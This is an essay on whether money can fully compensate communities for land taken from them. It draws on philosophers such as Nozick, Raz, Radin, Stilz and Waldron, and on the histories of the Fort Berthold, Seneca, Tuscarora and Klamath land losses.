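Nozick allowed some boundary crossings without consent, mainly where consent would be impossible or extremely expensive to get, for example because nobody knows in advance who the victim will be or because the victim is in a monastery under a vow of silence. But he did not count the victim's refusal as such an obstacle. A protected community is easy to find, and it usually has a council that can give or refuse consent. A tribe that holds its land in common is also a single owner, so a buyer would not have to bargain with a thousand owners, as in Calabresi and Melamed's park example.

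Nozick's theory fits communities less well in another respect, because the boundaries he described surround individuals. He wrote that "voluntary consent opens the border", but when a council agrees to a sale or refuses one, its decision also binds the members who disagree. His arguments support a right to refuse, but they do not settle who should exercise it for land held in common.

### Raz on incommensurable values

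Nozick set aside the possibility that some injuries cannot be compensated at all. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz explained how this might be so. He called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

If two options are equally valuable, a slight improvement to one should make it the better choice. Someone with no preference between a ten-dollar note and two fives, for example, will choose whichever comes with an extra dollar. Now suppose a community cannot say whether it would be better off with its mountain or with $1 billion. Another thousand dollars would probably not decide the matter, which suggests that the mountain and the billion are not equal in value. If so, no figure exists that a court could award as the mountain's "full and exact equivalent."

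Raz also argued that refusing certain trades is part of what it means to have certain relationships. A person might take a well-paid job that means a month away from his wife, yet feel insulted by an offer of money just to stay away from her. He can feel this way without thinking his marriage is worth more than any amount of money. A person who would consider the offer does not have that kind of relationship. Some Sioux may see the Black Hills this way, which would explain how Edward Charging Elk could propose to accept the fund as rent but not as the price of the land.

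Goodin rejects incommensurability because he thinks it makes hard choices too easy. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the French Resistance. If neither choice was better, Goodin says, the student might as well have flipped a coin. But flipping a coin makes sense when options are equal, and Raz denied that incommensurable options are equal. He thought such a choice could matter enormously even though reason did not settle it.

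Raz's position is more convincing. If reason does not determine whether a community should prefer the mountain or the money, an appraiser has no expertise that entitles him to choose for it. This supports giving the community a veto, although it could also reasonably choose the money.

### Radin on property and personhood

Margaret Jane Radin argued in *Property and Personhood* (1982) that people need some control over things in the outside world to develop as persons. She distinguished personal property, whose loss causes pain that a replacement cannot relieve, from fungible property, which its owner would happily exchange for something of equal market value. Insurance money makes up for a ring stolen from a jeweller, but not for a wedding ring stolen from someone who loves it. Radin thought that personal property, with the home as a leading example, deserved stronger protection than fungible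 property.

On this test, a reservation may contain both kinds of property. The tribe might treat timber it grows for sale as fungible and a burial ground as personal. Radin's theory would then support a veto over the burial ground, while full payment might be enough for the timber.

Radin did not want the law to protect every attachment, because some attachments harm the people who have them. She relied on a broad social consensus to tell healthy attachments from unhealthy ones. For a protected community, this leaves open the same question as Lee's fairness argument, which is whether to go by the views of the tribe or those of the surrounding county. The choice matters because the people who want the land generally belong to the county.

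### Stilz on plans that depend on a place

Anna Stilz, a political philosopher, thinks that people removed from their land lose more than ownership. In Public Ethics Radio's *Anna Stilz on Occupancy Rights* (2013), she describes a right to live permanently in a place and to use it for social, cultural and economic practices. Children and homeless people have this right even if they own nothing. It is also separate from a government's right to make law there.

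She bases occupancy on "located life plans," the projects and relationships that structure a life and depend on being in a particular place. The Sioux needed to live where they could hunt buffalo, office workers need offices nearby, and churchgoers need to be able to reach their church. Most people also want to live near their friends, and even moving a whole community together breaks some ties, because its members usually have friends outside it. The dependence on place is strongest where a religion requires worship at a particular site, such as the Blue Lake of Taos Pueblo.

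Removal therefore wrongs people even when they receive full market value, because that pays only for their property and they have also lost their right of occupancy. A child who owns no property would receive nothing, although she too has lost her home and her friends. Heyward (2020) extends the argument with a right against "nonspatial removal", in which people remain where they are but lose their located plans, for example because a mine makes a nearby meadow useless for prayer.

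However, Stilz's right is weaker than ownership. It does not necessarily include income from the land or control over its minerals, so the gold taken from the Black Hills would require a separate claim. Groups that need the same territory may have to share it, even if each must change some of its practices. Descendants also do not automatically inherit the right. Stilz believes that the Cherokee, whom the United States forced out of Georgia, now flourish in Oklahoma and have no practices that require them to return. But she thinks the worship at Blue Lake could support a claim that lasts for generations.

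Her theory also covers territorial rule. In an interview with Morales-Gálvez (2021), *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, she said that a minority that has long felt alienated from its state has a claim to govern itself if it can run reasonably just institutions on a territory. A state may override that claim to prevent a disaster such as civil war, but it may not withdraw self-government whenever it likes.

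Stilz thinks that, for some people, something other than the original land could be an adequate replacement. For the grandchildren of Palestinian refugees, many of whom have never seen their family's village, she considers several remedies besides return to Israel. These include resettlement in the West Bank and Gaza with help and special compensation, or a different territory where they could have some political autonomy. On her view, these descendants would need a territory and some power over it as well as money.

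### Waldron on claims that lapse

Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, is the best-known critic of claims based on old injustices. Douglas Sanderson summarizes three of his arguments in an abstract posted on Turtle Talk under the title *Douglas Sanderson's "Against Supercession"* (2011). Waldron argues that nobody can restore victims to the position they would have been in without the injustice, because nobody can know what that position would have been. He also argues that entitlements fade with time, and that changed circumstances can make a situation just even though it began unjustly, which he calls supersession.

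Waldron illustrates supersession with groups living on a dry plain, each with its own waterhole. While there is plenty of water, a group that forces its way into another's waterhole commits an injustice. Then a drought dries up every waterhole but that one. Justice now requires the owners to share it, so the intruders may stay, even though they were wrong to come. Waldron explains in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis* that he developed the idea for lands that Europeans settled, such as New Zealand and the United States. Millions of people who did nothing wrong now live on land that their predecessors stole. They have homes and plans that depend on staying there, and they need somewhere to live as much as anyone does.

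This is a serious objection to returning whole territories. Stilz agrees with much of it, since she also thinks innocent descendants of settlers can acquire a right to stay. The US Supreme Court relied on similar considerations when it ruled against the Oneida in 2005, pointing out that other people had governed and developed the area for generations.

The objection has less force in many actual disputes. In *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, Patton argues that Waldron shows only that supersession can happen in limited circumstances, and that it is unclear whether colonial Australia meets the conditions. In the waterhole example, the intruders need the water to survive. The Sioux tribes are asking for federal land in the Black Hills, not for anyone's house, so the government would have to show that a comparable need prevents it from returning that land.

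Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, distinguishes the return of property from reparation for a wrong. He argues that present needs may override a claim to return, but that the claim to reparation survives. On this view, a community that cannot get its land back may still be owed reparation. Sanderson adds that the wrongs against Indigenous peoples continue today.

Even if Waldron is right that changed circumstances can supersede a past injustice, this cannot justify a new taking, because circumstances have not yet changed. If it could, a taker who expected them to change in his favour would have good reason to seize land and wait. Christian Barry raised this worry about Stilz's theory when he interviewed her. She answered that expelled people almost always keep a right to return, and that the first settlers almost always have a duty to leave.

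### Stern on recovery from losing a home

Law professor Stephanie Stern challenged Radin's view of the home in *Residential Protectionism and the Legal Mythology of Home* (2009). Radin had relied largely on intuition. Stern reviewed psychological research on moving and displacement and found little evidence that people need to keep a particular house to flourish. Most people who have to move recover reasonably well, and their relationships matter more to their sense of self than the house does. Stern concluded that American law protects homes too strongly, often in ways that harm other people.

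Her evidence is a good reason to doubt what people say before they move. Psychologists have often found that people overestimate how long a bad event will upset them, so some of those who told Nadler and Diamond they would refuse any price might have been content in a new house a year later. If recovery is usual, a modest bonus above market value could cover most of a typical household's emotional loss. It would also be hard to justify stopping a hospital or railway because of distress that will probably pass.

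But Stern's argument is about houses. A family that moves across town keeps its language and citizenship, and it can usually still visit its friends. If relationships matter more than buildings, a taking that scatters a whole community is much worse than one that moves a single household, and Stern's evidence gives no reason to expect the community to recover as well as the household would. A tribe that moves together might do better, provided it finds land where it can still govern itself.

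People often recover from a loss by finding new things to care about. In Goodin's terms, they have then replaced their ends and not merely their means. They may be just as happy as before, and any assessment of the harm should count this, but it does not show that the taker was entitled to make them change.

### Experiments on offers of money for sacred land

In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested how people react to offers of money for land or rights they hold sacred. They surveyed about 600 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, more than 500 Palestinian refugees and about 700 Palestinian students. Nearly half of the settlers said it was never permissible to give up land there. About four-fifths of the refugees said the same about the right to return to their families' homes in Israel, as did more than half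 of the students about Palestinian sovereignty over Jerusalem.

Each person read a hypothetical peace deal that required a concession on the sacred issue. Some read the deal with nothing added. Others read it with an added material benefit, which on an economic view should make it more attractive. In a third version, the other side also gave up something it held sacred. In a 2009 New York Times article, *How Words Could End a War*, Atran and Ginges gave an example of how large the benefits could be. Western countries would pay a new Palestinian state $10 billion a year for 100 years if Palestinians gave up the right of return.

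Among people who held the issue sacred, those who read the deal with the added benefit reported more anger or disgust, and more support for violent opposition, than those who read it without the benefit. The opposition fell when the other side made a painful symbolic concession. People who did not hold the issue sacred did not react against the benefit in this way.

*Sacred Values and Conflict over Iran's Nuclear Program* (Dehghani et al., 2010) later found a similar effect. A fairly small but politically important share of Iranians treated nuclear energy as sacred, and offers of economic rewards increased their anger and their disapproval of a deal.

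The refugees' situation resembles that of a community offered payment for lost land, but the studies have limits. The deals were all hypothetical, as in Nadler and Diamond's experiments. The Middle Eastern participants were also living through an armed conflict, in which accepting money from outsiders can look like betrayal. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to hold something sacred, so participants who did may have differed in other ways from those who did not. A person angered by an offer might also accept it after ten years of poverty.

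Still, the results count against the idea that every refusal is a request for more money. They also suggest that the terms of a settlement can matter as much as the amount, so the apology in Ngai Tahu's settlement may have helped win members over. The Indian Claims Commission could offer only money, and in these experiments offers of money made the people with the strongest objections angrier.

### Members who would rather sell

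All these arguments for treating land as special carry a risk for the people who live on it. If nobody may sell sacred land, a member who is poor, or who does not share the religion, may have a claim to a valuable asset but no way to use it. The Sioux members who sued for their share of the Black Hills fund were in a similar position. The idea that land is priceless can also be convenient for outsiders, because they can admire a people's devotion to it without paying them.

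Goodin's example of a painter shows why it can be acceptable to sell something irreplaceable. He objects to forced trades, but not to an artist selling a unique painting because she needs the money. Nozick went further and held that a person may agree to almost anything that affects only himself. Neither argument supports the federal restriction on sales of tribal land, which needs a different defence, such as the interests of later generations.

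A community veto is less restrictive than a ban on sales because the community can decide to sell, but it can still trap a minority. If 60 of 100 members want to keep a mountain and 40 want to sell it, either decision imposes some members' choice on the others. The group could pay dissenters who want to leave, but a poor tribe might not be able to afford it, and a generous payment might tempt so many to leave that the group could not survive. Philosophical arguments about irreplaceable land do not resolve this conflict, since the 40 may be just as clear about their own ends as the 60.

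### Which losses money can make good

Money can replace income from timber, crops or rent, and it can buy ordinary farmland or housing if similar property is for sale. It can also pay for moving and for the time a community needs to re-establish itself. If these are its only losses, a community that receives enough money promptly may have no complaint about the outcome, even if it objects to having had no choice.

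Neighbours and local institutions are harder to replace. A cheque to each household will not keep people together, but a payment that lets them move as a group might. Goodin makes a similar point about disabled people, who often need a ramp at the city hall more than they need individual payments.

Money cannot replace a sacred site, a burial ground or any place that people value because of what happened there. It also cannot buy territorial rule or a veto, although a government could grant both over new land. If the old land provided these things, payment alone does not leave the community as autonomous as before.

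Goodin would still want the government to pay after an irreplaceable loss, because ends-displacing compensation is better than nothing. A community can reasonably use such money for schools or clinics without agreeing that they are a fair exchange for its mountain. But a government still deciding whether to take the mountain cannot count the schools and clinics as a replacement for it.

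## Tribes that were paid for flooded land and stayed together

Between the 1940s and the 1960s, reservoirs behind several large American dams flooded parts of Indian reservations. The tribes received money for the flooded land and kept their governments and the rest of their territory. These cases are a more favorable test of the premise of replacement than the old land claims, because the first payments came within a few years of the loss and each tribe still had a council that could use the money.

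### The Tuscarora ruling

After the Tuscarora lost a war with colonists in the Carolinas around 1710, most of the survivors fled to New York. From 1804 they used the $15,000 proceeds of their North Carolina land to buy 4,329 acres near Niagara Falls, next to two smaller tracts they already held. In the 1950s New York's power authority wanted 1,383 acres, about 22% of the reservation, for a hydroelectric plant's reservoir. It offered $1.5 million, or more than $1,000 an acre, and promised to move or replace the 37 houses there and build a community centre, but the tribe refused.

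In *Federal Power Commission v. Tuscarora Indian Nation* (1960), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Tuscarora land to be taken for a power project, even though the Federal Power Commission had found that the project would interfere with the reservation's purpose. Federal law prohibited such interference, but the majority held that the rule covered only reservations in which the United States owned an interest. The Tuscarora had bought their replacement land themselves and owned it outright, so they had less protection than a tribe whose land belonged to the government.

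The statute against selling tribal land without federal approval did not help them either, because it did not bind the government or the companies and agencies the government licensed. The tribe called the power authority's offer "an empty gesture" because the same statute barred it from selling the land on its own, although the authority could still condemn the land.

Justice Black, writing for three dissenters, admitted that using other land would cost more and displace more people. He still thought the power authority should need explicit permission from Congress. "Some things are worth more than money and the costs of a new enterprise," he wrote. But he accepted that Congress could give that permission, so even under his view the tribe could not have blocked a taking that Congress approved.

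### Garrison Dam at Fort Berthold

The Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara share the Fort Berthold Reservation in North Dakota. (The Fort Berthold test, which the courts used in the Black Hills case, came from a dispute over an earlier land sale.) In the 1940s most of their members lived on the wooded bottomlands of the Missouri River, where they farmed and raised cattle. After severe floods downstream, Congress approved five large dams on the river in 1944. According to *Impacts of the Army Corps of Engineers' Pick-Sloan Program* (Capossela, 2015), the Army engineers chose sites that would limit the damage to cities in the Dakotas, and the reservoirs covered more than 356,000 acres of tribal land.

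The Fort Berthold council passed a resolution against selling, in which it described the tribes as "as nearly self-supporting as the average white community" and warned that the reservoir would cover practically all the land that gave their cattle feed and winter shelter.

Work on Garrison Dam began in 1946, three years before Congress settled the payment. In 1948 the tribal council's chairman, George Gillette, signed a contract of sale in tears. According to Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights group, he said it was tearing the tribes' treaty and constitution "to shreds". GAO's *Compensation Claims Analyses Overstate Economic Losses* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors, found signs that the tribes accepted the government's figure because they feared further resistance would bring them less. The House Committee on Public Lands' *Providing for the Ratification by Congress of a Contract*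 (1949) treated the deal as a purchase, but in practice the tribes could influence only the price because the dam was already under construction.

Congress paid $12,605,625 for about 152,360 acres. It paid $5,105,625 for land and buildings and for moving people, cemeteries and monuments, and $7.5 million for "all other claims", including the tribes' spiritual ties to the land and the benefits of living beside the river. Congress had no comparable sales, so it added up the losses it could price and chose a lump sum for the rest. Almost 60% of the payment was for the kinds of loss that market value usually leaves out. This is unusually good evidence for the premise of measure, but the total was only 57% of the $21,981,000 that the tribes had said the land was worth.

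At a 2001 hearing held on the reservation, Senator Kent Conrad of North Dakota said the tribes had lost a quarter of their reservation and 94% of their farmland (Senate Committee on Indian Affairs, *Equitable Compensation Act*, 2001). He said the reservoir had covered the tribal headquarters at Elbowoods, along with roads, bridges and a hospital, and that the government had moved 325 families, about 80% of the members. Thomas (2021), in a history column for Prairie Public, gives figures of 300 families and 1,700 people.

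By 1954 most of them were living on the plains above the valley, some in a new settlement called New Town. The soil there was poorer and water was scarce. The tribes could not use the new shoreline for grazing, hunting or fishing, and the lake now separated their communities. Congress had also provided for the money to be divided equally among members, but had not stopped creditors from collecting old debts from their shares. Capossela writes that the reservation's cattle economy never fully recovered, and that the Army engineers failed to replace the lost roads, schools and water systems.

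### How Congress arrived at a second payment

In 1986 a committee appointed by the Interior Secretary concluded that the first payment had been inadequate. It recommended between $178.4 million and $411.8 million more for Fort Berthold.

A consultant for the tribes had produced the lower figure. He assumed that each family would have earned the national median income, $3,319 in 1950, and calculated how much money would produce that income forever at about 3.5% interest. This came to roughly $95,000 per family. The total for the reservation was $40 million, or $178.4 million in mid-1980s dollars.

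GAO objected that families on the reservation had earned much less than the national median, that the consultant had assumed they would have no work at all after the move, and that he had not subtracted the money Congress had already paid. These criticisms of the estimate are sound, but a family that grows its own food and cuts its own firewood needs less cash, so its reported income understates what it loses when its land is flooded.

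GAO suggested starting instead with the $9,375,375 gap between what the tribes had asked for in 1949 and what they received. In 1990, that gap came to $51.8 million when adjusted for inflation, or $149.2 million with interest at the corporate bond rate. GAO took no position on whether Congress should pay anything, but in 1992 Congress created a $149.2 million fund for the tribes.

The higher figure implies compound interest of about 7.2% a year for 40 years. At the 5% simple interest used for the Black Hills award, the same shortfall would have grown to only $28.1 million. GAO's method resembles Bell and Parchomovsky's proposal to let owners name their own price, except that nothing discouraged the tribes from naming a high one. They may just as easily have named a low one, because the government they were negotiating with was already building the dam.

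Conrad, who wrote the bill, told ICT that he never thought the amount was fair, only that it was the best he could get. He got the bill past the limits on new spending by having the interest build up for five years, which put the cost outside the period Congress counted in its budget. The tribes could not spend any of the money until October 1997, about 48 years after Congress made the first payment.

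### What the fund paid for

The tribes may spend only the interest, and the Interior Department must approve their plans. At the 2001 hearing their chairman, Tex Hall, said the money had created more than 100 jobs. It had paid for scholarships, road equipment and 12 homes for elders, and it had secured the bonds for a factory that built houses and employed more than 50 people. The fund also allowed the tribes to borrow cheaply to expand their casino and hotel.

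This is good evidence for the premise of replacement. A tribal government with a permanent income could invest in projects that no single family could have afforded with its share of the 1949 money.

Hall also complained that the tribes were using part of the income to pay for services he thought the federal government already owed them, including about $500,000 a year for an underfunded clinic. He said the tribes still lacked the hospital and schools that the Army engineers had promised half a century earlier. He and Conrad agreed that Congress had never paid a further $60 million for irrigation under the 1992 law. Because Hall wanted more federal money, he had reason to stress what was missing and to show that the tribes had spent the money they had already received well.

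### Kinzua Dam and the Seneca Nation

In the Treaty of Canandaigua of 1794, the United States set a property rule by promising the Seneca that their land in western New York would remain theirs "until they choose to sell". In the 1950s the Army Corps of Engineers nevertheless planned a dam at Kinzua, Pennsylvania, to protect Pittsburgh and other places from floods. The reservoir would extend upstream into the Seneca's Allegany Reservation.

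After the courts ruled that Congress could flood the land, the Seneca kept looking for a way to stop the dam. The Buffalo public broadcaster BTPM (2018) reports that their president, George Heron, proposed another site, but the engineers rejected it. In August 1961 President Kennedy wrote to the Seneca that it was too late to halt construction. Verelst's *Kinzua Dam* (1969) is organised around four matters Kennedy raised in that letter, including the possibility of acquiring nearby land to replace what the Seneca would lose.

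The project took about 10,000 acres, a third of the reservation, and displaced roughly 600 Seneca. Workers burned the empty houses. John, a tribal councillor who was 77 when SNI News (2026) published his account, said the valley had "looked like a war zone". EHN's *The complicated history of the Kinzua Dam* describes Coldspring, a settlement that the project also removed. The Seneca elder Stephen Gordon grew up there among fluent Seneca speakers, and his great-grandmother allowed no English in the house.

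Congress's *H.R. 1794, act to authorize payment for certain interests in lands* (1964) became law on 31 August 1964, a year before the dam was finished. It gave the Seneca $15 million, including about $12 million for rehabilitation, which covered new development, education and help for the displaced families. The dam cost about $108 million.

The Seneca built modern houses in two new settlements, Steamburg and Jimersontown, on their remaining reservation land. They also built community buildings and set up a scholarship fund. As at Fort Berthold after 1992, the money was most useful where the tribe could plan for all its members.

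The payment came with a condition that the Interior Department prepare a plan to end federal supervision of the Seneca, in line with the termination policy of the time. According to the Bureau of Indian Affairs, the tribal council answered that a majority of its members were "opposed to any form of termination". Congress never ended the supervision. If it had, the Seneca would have been compensated for a third of one reservation but lost federal protection of all their remaining land. A guarantee of full payment does little to protect a community if the payer can attach a condition like this.

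### How the two tribes fared

Congress paid tribes very different amounts for flooded reservation land. The table includes the Standing Rock Sioux, who lost land to another dam on the Missouri. GAO also reviewed their payment.

| | Fort Berthold | Standing Rock | Seneca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the first payment law | 1949 | 1958 | 1964 |
| Acres | 152,360 | 55,994 | About 10,000 |
| Payment | $12.6 million | $12.2 million | $15 million |
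| Payment per acre | $83 | $218 | About $1,500 |

Fort Berthold received the least per acre, although it suffered the greatest upheaval. Inflation explains little of the difference, because prices rose by only about 30% between 1949 and 1964. The land differed in value, but most of the money in the two later laws was for rehabilitation, which the 1949 law did not include.

Both tribes lost their veto. The Fort Berthold council signed a contract under pressure, the Seneca never agreed, and both dams were built.

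Both tribes lost some of their territorial authority but kept governing the land that remained. At Fort Berthold the United States bought the flooded land outright, and Capossela cites later cases in which courts held that two Sioux tribes could not regulate hunting by non-Indians on land taken for the Missouri dams, even inside their own reservations. The Seneca kept more, since the bills discussed at the Senate Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs' *Kinzua Dam (Seneca Indian Relocation)* (1964) hearing were for a flowage easement, a right to flood land that somebody else continues to own. More than 45 years later the Seneca sought the licence for a hydroelectric plant at the dam, arguing in Buffalo's Fire's *Seneca Nation Seeks Kinzua Hydro License* that the plant used their land and water every day and that the historic injustice entitled them to run it.

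The tribes' means of living changed more than a comparison of their total value would show. Fort Berthold families went from cattle, gardens and timber to wages and federal programmes, and the Seneca also lost places where they had farmed, hunted and fished. Both tribes have since earned money from casinos, and Fort Berthold has earned a great deal from oil, so their present incomes are weak evidence of whether the compensation was enough.

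Both communities have survived as groups, though some of what held them together is gone. Before the opening prayer at the 2001 hearing, an elder named Tony Mandan said he did not know how many people in the room still spoke his language. The dams are only partly responsible, because for generations public schools had been pushing Native children to give up their languages.

Other people in the Kinzua valley had no remaining territory of their own to move to. *Specifications for Allegheny Reservoir U.S.A.C.E. Report*, part of a Seneca digital history, records that the reservoir also displaced seven non-Native communities and flooded the Cornplanter Grant, land in Pennsylvania that belonged to the heirs of a Seneca chief. The heirs lost their whole settlement, while families on the Allegany Reservation could move uphill and still live under their own government.

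### Research on people displaced by dams

Michael Cernea, a sociologist who worked at the World Bank, listed eight ways forced resettlement makes people poorer. They lose land, jobs and homes. They are pushed to the margins of society, go short of food, and become ill or die more often. They lose access to common resources such as forests and pasture, and their community ties break down. Paying people the value of their house and field addresses only some of these harms. Nearly every item applies to Fort Berthold, where tribal members lost their farmland, hospital and common timber in a few years.

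The anthropologist Thayer Scudder surveyed 50 large dams around the world for his 2005 book *The Future of Large Dams*. He had enough information to judge the outcome at 44. The living standards of most displaced people had improved at three dams (7%), returned to their earlier level at five (11%) and fallen at the other 36 (82%).

Scudder started his career in 1956 by studying 57,000 Tonga people whom a dam would displace in southern Africa, and for decades he hoped that well-run projects would do more good than harm. By age 84 he had concluded that large dams were not worth their cost, as Leslie (2014) reported in the New York Times.

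Later research has not been much more encouraging. *Resettlement from large dams*, a review by the London research institute IIED, found that good outcomes were rare in the published studies. International lenders had improved their rules for protecting displaced people, but no published evidence confirmed that those people were faring better as a result. Researchers may study failures more often than successes, which would make the record look worse than it is.

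These studies are also an imperfect test of full compensation, because many of the people in them did not receive it. Minardi (2019) notes in *The Impacts on Livelihoods and Social Capital from Dam-Induced Resettlement* that displaced people often get too little for the resources they lose. When living standards fall after an inadequate payment, the compensation was set too low or not paid in full, and the fall does not show whether a larger sum could have replaced the land.

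### What separates better outcomes from worse

Usable replacement land makes a large difference. In India, families who had to leave their villages for the Sardar Sarovar dam, many of whom received farmland elsewhere, were better off three decades later than former neighbours who had been allowed to stay. They had more televisions and mobile phones and better access to schools, hospitals and markets. This is the strongest evidence here that a forced move can leave a community materially better off, although it does not measure how far the families still governed themselves. The Missouri tribes had no comparable option because the reservoirs had covered the river bottoms and no similar tribal land remained.

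The outcome also depends on whether the taker commits to making sure that people recover, which demands more than paying for their losses. In a review of projects it had helped finance, the World Bank found that resettlement succeeded even in the remote Chinese district of Yantan because officials had a clear duty to restore people's incomes. At Fort Berthold, the Army engineers had made promises about a hospital and schools, but nobody made them keep those promises.

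Who controlled the money affected what it could replace. The 1949 payment went in equal shares to families who were starting again on poor land, some of them in debt. The tribes held the later fund collectively and could use it for roads and scholarships year after year.

Delays in compensation did harm that later interest could not undo. The Seneca received rehabilitation money while families were still moving, so they could use it to build houses for them. At Fort Berthold, most of the people who had farmed the bottomlands were old or dead before the second fund paid for anything.

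The second payment was possible because the tribal government survived. The Fort Berthold council pressed its case for decades, which scattered families would have found much harder to do. The council also recovered some land when the Interior Department later announced the return of 24,959 acres, about a sixth of what had been taken. Most of this was grassland above the flood line, not the fertile river bottom.

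The tribes had no legal right to the $149.2 million, because the 1949 law had declared the first payment a complete and final settlement of all their claims. They received it because a senator spent four years persuading his colleagues, after the Interior Department opposed the committee's recommendation in 1987.

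## When members are bought out one by one

The Fort Berthold council could press for a second payment because it still existed. If every member takes a share of the money and leaves, nobody remains to press for more. The premise of recipient, that the community survives as owner of the money, fails if a group held the land but individuals receive the payment. Most members of the Klamath Tribes of Oregon received individual payments for tribal land in 1961, and something close to this happened in the village of Cheshire, Ohio, in 2002.

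### The policy of termination

When the United States recognises a tribe, it deals with the tribe as a government, holds its land in trust and provides services such as health care. Under the policy of termination, Congress ended that relationship for one tribe after another. A congressional resolution of August 1953 aimed to make Indians subject to the same laws as other citizens and to end "their status as wards of the United States", according to the Oregon Encyclopedia's *Termination*. Villeneuve writes in *Management Specialist* that the policy eventually reached 109 communities.

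Senator Arthur Watkins of Utah, the leading supporter of termination, called it a "freedom program". Supporters also said it would cut the federal budget and put reservation land back on the tax rolls. Opponents saw it as another attempt to force Native Americans to assimilate.

The Klamath had good reasons to want less supervision. In 1947 the government's superintendent had a staff of 123 on their reservation, while the tribe's council employed 15. Members later complained that a superintendent called himself their "legal guardian" and withheld payments for arbitrary reasons. Congress intended to end the tribe's legal status, but *What is it to Withdraw?*, a study based on the minutes of the Klamath and Navajo councils, finds that Klamath leaders at first took the talk of freedom to mean more power for the tribe.

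The Klamath were an early target for termination because they owned valuable timber and officials considered them well assimilated. Tribes that officials thought less ready had more room to negotiate. In October 1958 the Navajo council heard a statement from Interior Secretary Fred Seaton that it was "absolutely unthinkable" to force termination on a tribe unless a clear majority understood and accepted it. The Klamath had voted six months earlier, but nobody had asked them whether they accepted termination.

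### What the Klamath could choose

An 1864 treaty set apart a reservation for the Klamath, the Modoc and the Yahooskin, whom the government treated as one tribe. By 1958 the reservation covered 862,657 acres, about 694,000 of them forest. The tribe owned the timber in common, and by the 1950s each member received about $800 a year from its sale.

Wade Crawford, a tribal member and former superintendent of the reservation, campaigned for years to divide the property among the members. In the 1940s the tribe's General Council, which every member could attend, rejected his plan by 95 votes to 4. It then drafted a bill for members who wanted to leave. They would receive their shares in cash, not land, so the reservation would stay whole and the tribe would remain under federal trust. The Bureau of Indian Affairs turned down several versions.

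Congress passed the Klamath Termination Act in August 1954. The tribe's delegates in Washington had accepted the bill under pressure. They reported that Congress was very unlikely to release a payment to members except as part of the bill. In January 1955 a senior official told the General Council that the Interior Secretary wanted the Council's instructions but "could proceed even without your consent".

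The Act closed the membership roll at midnight on the day it became law, and children born later could not join. Levine, in *The Termination of the Klamath Indians*, describes a father of ten with five children on the roll and five who were legally not Indians.

Each of the 2,133 people on the final roll could withdraw from the tribe and take a share of its property in cash, or remain and hold a share in a private trust. Nobody could vote to keep the reservation as it was. The government would sell enough of the tribe's property to pay the people who withdrew.

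### The vote of April 1958

Adults voted for themselves and for their children. Anyone who failed to return a ballot counted as remaining. Some accounts give the share of members who withdrew as 77% and others as 78%, probably because the Bureau of Indian Affairs announced a preliminary count in April and a final one in June.

| | Preliminary count, 28 April | Final count, 13 June |
|---|---|---|
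| Withdrew | 1,649 (77.3%) | 1,659 (77.8%) |
| Voted to remain | 74 (3.5%) | 80 (3.8%) |
| No valid ballot | 410 (19.2%) | 394 (18.5%) |

These figures include children. Trustees later managed the money of 779 minors who had withdrawn, so adults had chosen for nearly half of the people who left. Only 80 people actively chose to remain. Elnathan Davis, whom Levine interviewed in 1972, still carried his unused ballot in a briefcase. He had refused to vote because he did not regard cash or a new trust as a real choice.

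Many members did not understand what they were voting on. At a council meeting in January 1958, one asked, "What is it to withdraw?" Another wanted to know who would look after those who stayed, and whether the government would "send someone to sit in a swivel chair". Villeneuve writes that many people did not realise that taking the money meant losing their tribal membership. She also writes that far more withdrew than approved of termination. In a 1956 survey, only 14 of 100 members interviewed believed the tribe had asked for termination.

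Members who did understand the choice had reasons to be wary of the trust. The Klamath Tribune (1958), a newspaper for members, reported Crawford's warning that those who remained would have very little say in how the trust was run. Crawford was hardly neutral, since he wanted the property divided, but the trustee did turn out to be a bank, the U.S. National Bank of Oregon.

Confusion does not explain every vote. Seldon Kirk, who chaired the General Council for many years and opposed termination throughout, admitted in a 1961 farewell letter in the Klamath Tribune that many members had favoured it.

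### How the forest became cash

The Interior Secretary had appointed Thomas Watters, a former mayor of nearby Klamath Falls, to help carry out the Act. Watters soon concluded that the Act was unworkable. If three-quarters of the members withdrew, he would have to sell about three-quarters of the property within a year, which would flood the timber market and lower prices. He told the council that the sales would probably have done no harm if only a few members had wanted cash.

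In February 1958 the Bureau of Indian Affairs announced that the tribe's property had a "realization value" of $121.7 million, or about $57,000 for each member. This was the price the property might fetch if the government sold it within two years and about 70% of the members withdrew. Crawford complained that this estimate was only 75% of the full appraised value.

Seaton had already proposed that the government pay the realization value for any forest that private companies would not buy if they had to manage it sustainably. In a letter published by the Bureau of Indian Affairs, he argued that this was the most the Klamath could expect under existing law. That was true, but the law had lowered the price by requiring a quick sale, so the government would have bought the forest at a discount that its own timetable had created.

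Watters and Oregon's Senator Richard Neuberger persuaded Congress to delay termination and provide for a federal purchase. Most of the reservation became the Winema National Forest. This saved much of the forest from rapid logging, but the tribe no longer owned it. A later appraisal valued the property at almost $91 million. In 1961 each person who had withdrawn received about $43,000, a quarter less than the estimate published before the vote. Some of them sued, and according to Levine they settled in 1972 for another $23 million, or about $12,000 each. This brought the total close to the original estimate, 11 years after the first payment.

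The people who remained kept 135,000 acres in the bank's trust. They had 22% of the shares but about 16% of the reservation's acreage. They voted every five years on whether to continue the trust. In 1964 they voted to keep it, and in 1969 they voted to end it. Davis and about 30 other shareholders argued that the second vote expressed no confidence in the bank and was not a decision to sell the land. They asked for a referendum on a new trust, and the bank refused. The trust ended in 1973, and the remaining land was sold for about $49 million, or roughly $103,000 a share.

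Even after inflation, that was about 40% more than the people who withdrew had received in 1961, and the remaining members had also collected payments from the trust for years, so they did better financially by staying. But they had hardly governed the land while they owned it, and they too ended up with cash.

### What happened to the Klamath afterwards

A payment of $43,000 could in principle have permanently replaced the $800 a year that each member had been receiving from timber by earning only about 1.9% annually. But many people spent the money quickly or lost it to swindlers. The Oregon History Project reports that unemployment in Klamath County became some of the worst in the state, that alcoholism and welfare rolls increased, and that many Klamath died young. It quotes a 1976 survey's conclusion that they had lost their land and "have nothing to show for that loss".

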